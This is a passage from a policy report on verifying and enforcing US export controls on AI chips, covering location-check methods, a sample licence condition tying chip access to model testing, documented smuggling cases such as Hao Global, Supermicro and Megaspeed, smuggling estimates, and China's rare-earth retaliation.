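| Video tour directed by an auditor | Staff can show chosen chips on demand | Relatively established | Medium | Cheaper than visits; faked video |
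| Random return request | A named chip was close enough to send back quickly | Novel | High | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies |
| Response delay | A running chip is near a known server | Novel | High | Under $1 million to develop and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run |
| Deeper customer checks | Who owns and controls the buyer | Established | Medium | Works only before the sale; incomplete data |
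| Audit of customer checks | The exporter really made its checks | Relatively established | Medium | Exporters may leave customers out |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | The order makes commercial sense | Relatively established | Low | Convincing front companies |
| Computing audit | How much computing each cloud customer received | Novel | Medium | Customers can split work among providers |

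The response-delay method relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its own secret key, so no other chip can answer for it. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there. An answer in 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server.

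A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, since the network may be busy. A smuggler could also take over the server that sends the messages, or use faster connections than the checker expected. The method cannot locate chips that are switched off or disconnected, such as those in a warehouse or on a ship. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing one that will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

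A random return request needs no new technology. BIS would pick a serial number from a register of exported chips and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to an American embassy or trade office. Suppose an operator has secretly sold a tenth of its 10,000 chips. Thirty random requests would have this chance of naming at least one missing chip:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If the operator had sold only 1 percent of its chips, BIS would need about 300 requests for a similar chance. Avellar and Grunewald expect the requests to add only a small fraction to the number of chips that data centres already remove for repair. This looks optimistic, because at the annual replacement rate they cite, 0.45 percent, the operator would replace about 45 chips a year, and even 30 requests would add two-thirds to that work. The burden would still be small for a site of that size.

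On-site inspection gives stronger evidence, although prosecutors allege that smugglers have fooled inspectors with dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend constant delay checks, followed by video or a visit if something looks wrong. They also warn that inspecting declared data centres does not reveal undeclared ones. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the sites that Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme.

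BIS would need help to do any of this on a large scale. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully close its resource gap. They propose letting accredited private auditors do much of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

None of the ten methods examines a model. A computing audit comes closest, because it can show that a customer has used enough computing to train a large one. An auditor can also look for the patterns of power and network use that training produces. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but this was in cooperative data centres where nobody was trying to disguise the training. Someone still has to test the model to find out whether its developer tested it honestly.

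### Certifying countries and licensing computing

The proposals that go furthest would make trade depend on safety. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a new international organisation to certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI meets agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to uncertified countries, and the organisation could require both restrictions for certification.

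Certifying countries leaves daily supervision to national regulators, who already have legal power over local developers. It also gives a government a reason to regulate, since all its companies would suffer if it lost its certificate. But even a careful developer would lose access if its country were uncertified. Customs officers would also have trouble telling which goods involved AI. American contractors already have a similar problem finding out which of their software tools contain DeepSeek's models.

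Other proposals focus on computing. Ansari summarises a plan by the researcher Haydn Belfield that includes an AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes enabling governments to halt all training above a chosen amount of computing by combining limits on chip production, a worldwide register of chips, and chips that stop working without a valid licence.

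One design gives such a chip an allowance that shrinks with every calculation. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence. Ansari describes a version with 10,000 small security blocks on each chip and fewer than 40,000 transistors per block. Together the blocks would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 percent.

This would enforce a safety duty directly, because a regulator could withhold the next licence until the developer had tested its model. But nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years to get enough of the chips into use. If work had started in 2026, enough chips would be in use some time between 2031 and 2034. By then Chinese developers may depend less on American chips, and chips already in use would have no such lock.

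### The Financial Action Task Force comparison

Trager and colleagues took some of their design from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. The FATF writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and sends experts to judge how well each country meets them. A country with serious gaps that agrees to close them goes on a public "grey list".

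Banks cut back their dealings with grey-listed countries on their own, although FATF cannot fine anyone and does not tell banks to stop. Unsanctioned banks in Belarus and Kyrgyzstan lost their correspondent banks through the same kind of de-risking.

Estimates of the damage vary. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP, or about $30 billion for a country with a GDP of $400 billion. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a milder effect in SWIFT payments. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. The two studies used different measures, and grey-listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so the 7.6 percent figure should not be taken as typical.

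The list seems to change what governments do. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were more likely to make terrorist financing a crime in the way FATF requires, and attributed this largely to pressure from markets. FATF also gives listed countries steps they can complete to get off the list. It put the United Arab Emirates on the grey list in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the country had carried out its plan and FATF assessors had visited. G42 has no comparable set of steps for keeping its chips.

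An AI grey list could similarly make chip sellers, lenders and cloud companies more cautious about a listed country. BIS's decision to require licences for chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries is a small step in this direction. The Vanguard USA reports that BIS may also add companies in countries that tolerate evasion to the Entity List. But one government wrote that list to protect its own export controls. FATF's members include both the United States and China, and they agreed on a standard before anyone began listing countries for failing to meet it.

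The comparison with FATF grey-listing is weakest for China. Grey-listing hurts countries that need foreign capital and foreign banks, whereas China's largest developers can raise money at home. FATF also judges laws and institutions, which change slowly. A country may need two years to leave the list, while a developer may release several new models in that time. An AI grey list would therefore put more pressure on the countries that host data centres than on the developers that rent them.

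### Objections to safety conditions

Chinese developers have good reason to suspect that the United States would use safety as a pretext for holding them back. The H200 terms protected American customers' supplies and came with a 25 percent tariff, neither of which makes a model safer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reply that all countries share an interest in keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. That is a fair argument for tracking chips, but it is less reassuring because the same strategy expects great powers to threaten sabotage against each other's AI projects. A government could answer the suspicion better by imposing the same conditions on its own developers first.

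Developers may also doubt that access will last, and the American record justifies that doubt. Companies that prepared for validated status under the Diffusion Rule lost the chance to use it when BIS repealed the programme, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. BIS also now claims that some rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, although it had never clearly said so before. A licence with a fixed term and written steps for restoring access would help. A later administration could still revoke it, so the developer would be wise to accept only duties whose benefits would outweigh their burdens within the term.

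The checks may deter buyers. Beijing reportedly worries that H200s contain hidden vulnerabilities, partly because the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. A location feature that communicates with Nvidia's servers would be unlikely to ease that concern. Returning randomly selected chips or having auditors from a third country visit would reveal less but cost more. Ansari suggests that verification hardware only needs to make tampering detectable, which is easier than preventing it, and describes designs that would use openly published security components.

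The hardest problem is that no standard exists for how safe a model should be. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests for dangerous abilities cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, so they would base a pause on the amount of computing used. But developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. A government can avoid part of the problem by setting conditions on what developers do instead of how their models perform. Whether a developer submitted its model for testing is a matter of fact, even if experts disagree about what score the model should get.

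### A sample condition

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia wants to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer for a year. That is about 31.7 million TPP, so BIS's rule on remote access requires a licence. BIS could grant it on these hypothetical terms:

1. The chips stay at the named site. Each month the data centre tells an independent auditor how much computing the developer has used.
2. If the developer trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a laboratory that both governments accept tests it for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The developer may not release the model or move its weights until the laboratory has finished, or until 21 days have passed.
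3. The developer reports any theft of weights within 72 hours.
4. A late report costs a fixed fee. Releasing or moving an untested model suspends access for up to 60 days, and access returns within a week of the test. Moving chips off the site ends the licence.
5. BIS may not change the terms during the year unless the auditor confirms a breach.

The second term requires the developer to take the test but does not set a pass mark. Both governments would see the result, and the developer's own government would decide what to do about it.

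The developer and the auditor can both predict when the test will be due. If the chips run at 40 percent of their maximum speed, the time needed to reach the threshold is:

10²⁵ ÷ (2,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days

By then the data centre will have billed about 7 million chip-hours. The auditor can compare the bills with the site's electricity use, ask for a few chips by serial number and use response delays to confirm that the others are nearby. To comply, the developer books the laboratory around the fourth month, hands over the model when training ends and releases it up to three weeks later.

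The developer might instead try to copy the weights out early. A trillion-parameter model is about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. If the data centre capped outbound data from the developer's machines at 20 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for text, copying the weights would take 50 days. The auditor would have time to notice, and the data centre would suspend access. If the developer still had to pay rent, a 60-day suspension would waste $7.2 million at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour.

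A more careful developer could stop training in Malaysia at 9 × 10²⁴ operations and finish on Huawei chips at home. The Malaysian records would then show nothing wrong. BIS could lower the threshold, but a lower threshold would catch more harmless models, and the developer could respond by moving more of the work to China. If the developer later published the model, the laboratory could test it and BIS could refuse to renew the licence, but nobody could recall copies that people had already downloaded.

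## How restricted chips reached China through intermediaries

A Chinese developer that cannot get a licence for an advanced chip may still be able to buy one from a smuggler. Smugglers usually use a pass-through company, which poses as the final customer while the chips go to someone else. By November 2026, American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations of AI chip smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

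Three cases are large enough or well enough documented to show what banks, sellers and inspectors could have noticed. The evidence is strongest for Hao Global, whose owner pleaded guilty. In the Supermicro case, one defendant has pleaded guilty and another denies the charges. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation, but prosecutors had announced no charges against it by late November 2026.

### Hao Global

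Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global near Houston in 2014, but the company did nothing until October 2024, when it began placing orders from a vacant office suite for Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. The Wire China reports that Hsu told compliance staff at the seller, the computer maker Lenovo, that the first batch was for a customer in the United States. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. For a later order, Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the customer. In total, he agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips for about $160 million.

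KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the US attorney in Houston called Hao Global a shell with virtually no assets. The company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Much of this money passed through intermediaries in other Asian countries. On 15 January 2025, Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order.

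Lenovo relied on what Hsu told it about the customer and on a written acknowledgement that the chips could not leave the country without a licence. Lenovo calls the deal a standard domestic sale to a customer that lied about its identity and paperwork, and The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. The first batch of chips left the United States in November 2024 under false shipping papers and reached Hong Kong without difficulty.

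BIS agents stopped the next shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, but the smugglers carried on through warehouses near New York. According to the criminal complaints, investigators then learned of pallets of Nvidia chips in New Jersey. They sent an undercover agent and quietly removed the goods. The smugglers thought thieves had taken the chips, and an associate paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled account. When trucks came to collect the chips, agents detained the goods again.

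Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The $160 million includes orders that never left the country, and prosecutors estimate that chips worth about $50 million reached China. Prosecutors accuse two other men of organising the relabelling of chips and the inspection before the ransom. Both have pleaded not guilty.

Hao Global's bank had a good chance of noticing that a company inactive for ten years was receiving large sums from abroad and passing them on almost at once. It could probably have seen this in autumn 2024, when the company needed $10.8 million for its first purchase, before those chips left the country. If the bank had questioned the January transfer, it would have had two days before the money went to Lenovo and about a month before the first chips from that order were due for collection.

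Hao Global's bank had little reason to suspect an export violation in particular, because the outgoing payments went to a well-known US company. The bank knew that the money came from a Hong Kong logistics company, but probably not that the chips were supposedly for a Thai AI company. Lenovo knew the supposed user but not necessarily the source of the money. The arrangement would have looked odd to anyone who knew both facts. Banks' reports of suspicious activity are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether the bank filed one.

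### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people over a much larger scheme. The apparent buyer was a South-East Asian firm identified in the indictment as Company-1. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Company-1 claimed that it would use the servers itself, but Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the manufacturer, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, one of its managers in Taiwan, were directing Company-1's orders for customers in China. The manufacturer is Supermicro, which has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor.

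Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company, and Alibaba as one of several final customers. Quartz (2026) notes that American authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba said it had no business relationship with OBON or Supermicro and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

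Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. The payments passed through banks in New York, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. The Justice Department's announcement does not identify who gave Company-1 the money.

As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space. At an audit in August 2025, the conspirators displayed thousands of non-working replica servers after shipping the real ones to China. In December they prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection.

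An inspector who checks labels and serial numbers can mistake a replica for a real server. Response-delay checks would have exposed these replicas if the inspector had insisted on switching the machines on.

The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how it first learned of the scheme. Its evidence includes surveillance footage of the replicas being prepared. By then, prosecutors say, at least $510 million worth of servers had gone to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

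The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty, with a trial set for 2 November 2026, and that Chang was a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore is investigating the company over possible false declarations and complained in November that it had cooperated only to a limited extent, which Supermicro disputes.

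Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it does not establish how large it was. The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers Company-1 bought, some of which may never have reached China.

The New York banks probably could not have recognised the violation from the payments. Company-1 was both the payer and the named customer, so nothing would have looked inconsistent, and other data-centre companies were placing similarly large orders.

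Company-1's own bank might have noticed payments that were missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the purchases at roughly 80,000 chips. If each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, running them all would take 120 megawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost:

120,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.10 ≈ $105 million a year

A data centre might pay its running costs directly or through its rent, but either way the money has to leave an account. A false lease can satisfy an auditor even if no rent is paid. A bank that compared Company-1's server purchases with its running costs could have become suspicious a few months after the first large deliveries. That would have been too late to stop those servers, but possibly early enough to stop the ones that left in spring 2025. The comparison works less well if a customer spreads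 its business across several banks.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, openly bought Nvidia hardware to put in data centres and rent out. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, its imports were worth at least $4.6 billion from 2023 to November 2025. Investigators suspect that some of the chips were sent to China. Having Chinese customers was not in itself evidence of smuggling, because companies and their lawyers generally regarded it as lawful at the time to rent Chinese firms chips located outside China.

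It is unclear who controlled Megaspeed. The Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025; company conducts internal probe* reports that it began in 2015 as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 all its shares moved to a British Virgin Islands company with the same Chinese name as Alice Huang, a businesswoman who became a director. By November 2023 a Singaporean businessman, Tan Yong Pong, owned the company that held the shares, and Huang was no longer listed as a director. But when Singapore's government later described its investigation, it called Huang the chief executive at the time, the chairperson and one of the key controllers. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

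The source of Megaspeed's money is also uncertain. Its assets grew about 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion. CNN reported, in an article carried by Scripps News, that corporate filings connected Megaspeed's subsidiaries with Alibaba, including through pledged collateral. The collateral might secure a loan or a long rental contract, neither of which would show that Alibaba received smuggled chips.

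The main evidence of missing chips comes from comparing imports with inventories. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the sites it checked. The other 50,000 or so could have gone to China, or they could have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia did not visit.

The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales data in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed the following month, when Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. According to a New York Times report cited by Tom's Hardware, large shipments continued to reach Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

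Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that inspections involving BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash* reports that none of the three has publicly confirmed this. Malaysia's trade minister did say in November 2026 that the ministry had received no evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law.

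Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, partly into possible false declarations about where servers were going. It found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, but barred her from returning because she had played down her role by giving inaccurate information. Its other investigations continue. In November 2026 the US Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed that Megaspeed was under criminal investigation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during the controversy and returned on 23 November. No court has yet tested the allegations.

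By the end of 2024, a bank could have seen most of the unusual facts about Megaspeed. An inactive subsidiary had changed owners twice in a year and then acquired billions of dollars in assets. These were good reasons to ask who controlled the company, but a successful new cloud company might have grown almost as fast during the AI boom. If Megaspeed sent chips to China, it did so after paying for them, and a bank that only handled payments would not have seen them leave. A lender that had taken the servers as collateral would have had a reason to count them, and probably a contractual right to do so.

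### The quarrel over listing Megaspeed

While investigators tried to establish what happened to the chips, American officials disagreed about whether to restrict Megaspeed. White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act since autumn 2025, according to an Axios report summarised by IBTimes UK. People familiar with the discussions said Lutnick resisted because listing the company could worsen trade tensions with China. Axios also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick about the delay at a White House meeting on 5 November 2026. The Commerce Department denies that the exchange took place.

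Bessent then made the disagreement public. Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay* reports that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had favoured putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, but Bessent said Commerce "has the pen". He also questioned whether Nvidia had known its client. Nvidia has since set up a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls.

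On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), these were the first additions to the list since October 2025. The United States had held off listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, as the Trump administration tried to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

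BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies because of the "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). This standard did not require BIS to prove that Megaspeed had smuggled anything. BIS had been investigating for about two years and could probably have met the standard much earlier. If the New York Times account is correct, the delay let many more chips reach a company that Nvidia had decided not to supply.

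The Treasury did not need Commerce's agreement to warn Megaspeed's banks privately. If it did warn them, it has not said so publicly. A cautious bank might then have stopped handling the company's payments to Nvidia, though it would have been cutting off a customer over suspicions that remain unproven.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the total

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power at the time, and three-quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. The range covers earlier years as well as 2025 and counts each of the newest chips as several H100-equivalents, though CNN later presented it as the number of chips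 smuggled in 2025 alone.

Epoch AI used two methods. For one, it used indictments and news reports for 2024 and 2025 to collect allegations that chips had left lawful channels, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from two cases.

| Case | Alleged H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 50% |
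| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 39% |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 0.6% |
| All others | About 28,000 | 10% |

Epoch AI then reduced these figures for doubt. It assumed that between half and all of Company-1's servers went to China, and that Megaspeed diverted anywhere between none and 50,000 of its chips. It also took off about a fifth because some allegations may be false or exaggerated. Using the middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation:

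(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

This figure covers only detected smuggling, so the next step is to divide it by the share of all smuggling that is detected.

| Share detected | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI ran a simulation that varied all these assumptions together. It gave a central estimate of about 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

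The detection rate matters most, and there is no direct evidence for it. Epoch AI chose 25 percent as its central value, influenced by estimates that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. But some investigations may still be secret, and Epoch AI points to the long gap between BIS's hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 and the indictment. Its documentation gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a footnote.

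The estimate is also sensitive to Megaspeed. In the rough calculation with a 25 percent detection rate, the total would be about 430,000 if Megaspeed had diverted nothing and 790,000 if it had diverted all 50,000 missing chips. One investigation could change the estimate this much because the calculation assumes three undetected chips for every detected one.

The other method starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal, so sellers advertise and journalists can talk to them. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The two lowest figures give fewer than 8,000 chips and the two highest give 1.8 million, although neither extreme is likely. After adding an allowance for buyers who do not use these sellers, Epoch AI reached a central estimate of about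 700,000 H100-equivalents for both years, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averaged the two results, giving more weight to the first. Averaging narrows the range because a high error in one method may cancel a low error in the other. This works best when the errors are unrelated, but several cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the published interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

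Two other estimates are broadly similar but not independent. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk built on their work to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI also took much of its resale method from Grunewald and Fist, so a mistake in Grunewald and Fist's assumptions about sellers would affect all three estimates.

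Nvidia told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically", partly because it does not repair restricted chips. The lack of repairs may deter some buyers, but others seem willing to accept the risk. The same article cites a Reuters report in which an American official said DeepSeek might have trained its latest model on restricted Blackwell chips.

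### Records of smaller purchases

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, drew more direct evidence from Chinese government procurement records and South-East Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts with companies that lacked the credentials for such work. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

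That is about $30,000 a chip, compared with roughly $22,500 for the H100s that Hao Global first bought from Lenovo. The difference may reflect other equipment and more expensive models, so it is only a rough guide to a smuggler's profit. CNN found a more recent purchase by Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has been on the Entity List since 2001. The university's procurement records showed that it bought four H200s for $250,000 in October 2026, but it has since deleted the records from its website.

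C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one server with eight H100s.

C4ADS found purchases and shipments totaling $15.1 million, or 0.6 percent of what Company-1 spent. C4ADS thinks this total almost certainly understates the problem, because it searched only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. This seems right, especially since smugglers have good reason to leave a chip's name off customs forms. The findings are therefore better evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese institutions than of how many do.

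Even small shipments of restricted chips can matter. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes the size of Hao Global's were unlikely to supply the enormous clusters needed to train leading models. But they might supply research institutes or military users that run simulations on smaller clusters.

### Warning signs the cases share

A fourth case closely resembles the others. In September 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small Californian company, over the alleged smuggling of more than $300 million in servers to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment cites bank records and alleges that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies. The supposed customers were in Malaysia and Singapore.

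| Warning sign | Where it appeared | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases far beyond the buyer's history or means | Hao Global and Megaspeed | The buyer's bank, from the first large payments |
| Logistics companies paying for servers | Hao Global; allegedly Earthmade | The buyer's bank, before it forwarded the money |
| No suitable place to run the servers | Hao Global; allegedly Company-1 | The seller or a lender, before delivery; the buyer's bank later |
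| Unclear or disguised control | Megaspeed; allegedly Company-1 | Banks and sellers, when they checked the customer |
| Someone interfering with checks | Allegedly Supermicro | The seller's compliance staff and directors |

Rapid growth is the least reliable of these signs, because lawful new cloud companies also grow quickly. A logistics company that pays for the servers it is supposed to deliver is much more suspicious, since customers normally pay carriers to move goods. The payment may have an innocent explanation, but a bank could ask for one before forwarding the money.

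Checking who controls a company takes more work. Fortune Global's registered owner was an individual, but The Wire China found that the company's website was set up with an e-mail address belonging to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen. Another company described Fortune Global as a Shengda subsidiary in its regulatory filings. A bank could find such links for a few large server customers, but not for every company that sends a payment.

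These signs come from cases that investigators discovered, so they may partly describe careless smugglers. A better-organised group might have an established business, plausible finances and a real data centre that uses only some of the chips the group buys. Investigators would learn little from such a group's payment records and would have to count the chips.

Sellers can sometimes prevent a violation with much simpler checks. In another U.S. Department of Justice case, prosecutors say a buyer placed an order in October 2023 that included 600 servers with chips from a California chipmaker, supposedly for use in Thailand. The sale fell through after the chipmaker tried and failed to verify the Thai customer. The buyer tried again in April 2024 with an order for 500 servers and a signed certificate naming a different Thai company as the end user, but that order also failed.

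## Retaliation and alternatives to the dollar

Closing a loophole can hurt the country imposing restrictions more than the loophole did if the target's government can withhold something in return. BIS ran into this problem in autumn 2025, when it tried to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through their subsidiaries.

### The Affiliates Rule

Until then, a listing covered a company and its branches in the same country, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed developer in Beijing could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and order through it, and BIS had to find and list each such subsidiary.

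The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), or Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025. It automatically extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they together owned 50 percent or more, copying the Treasury's 50 percent rule. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers and were liable even for honest mistakes. A significant minority stake held by a listed company counted as a warning sign.

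The rule added little for advanced AI chips, because BIS already required a licence to send them to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. It mattered more for less advanced goods. It also would not have caught most pass-through companies, since a listed buyer can use one without owning it. Owners can also sell shares to avoid such a rule. After the Treasury blocked the Chinese refiner Hengli in April 2026, its parent group cut the refinery's stake in a Singapore trading company from 100 percent to 5 percent. Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026) reports that Chinese local government bodies took the rest.

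### China's controls on rare earths

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets and in some of the thin films on chips. China had restricted exports of seven of them since April 2025. On 9 October, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2025) extended the controls to goods made in other countries. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, parts and coating materials if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. If a German factory made a $500 motor for a data centre's cooling system, fifty cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium in its magnets could be enough to require a Chinese licence to ship it to Virginia.

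The ministry would normally refuse licences for foreign military users, for companies on its own control lists, and for subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. It would decide case by case on items for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, which include all leading AI chips, and on items for AI research with potential military uses. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* notes that these rules closely follow American rules on re-exports and ownership.

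President Trump and President Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes this as an exchange of one suspension for the other. The negotiations also covered the larger dispute over tariffs, so the rare-earth controls may not have been the only reason BIS backed down. Most of China's controls on foreign-made goods would have started on 1 December 2025, so China obtained the US suspension before it had to enforce them.

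The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) scheduled the Affiliates Rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. But the United States and China agreed in September to extend their truce, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027, so the rule has been in force for only six weeks. China extended its own pause to the same date, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports.

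China has also suspended its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027. It imposed the ban in December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that exporters still need licences and may not supply the American military.

A country should account for the risk of retaliation like this before it imposes a restriction. Suppose a new rule would be worth $1 billion to the United States, but a rare-earth embargo in response would cost it $10 billion. The rule makes sense only if the chance of an embargo is below 10 percent. Retaliation can also hold up other measures, as it did when BIS added no companies to the Entity List for about a year.

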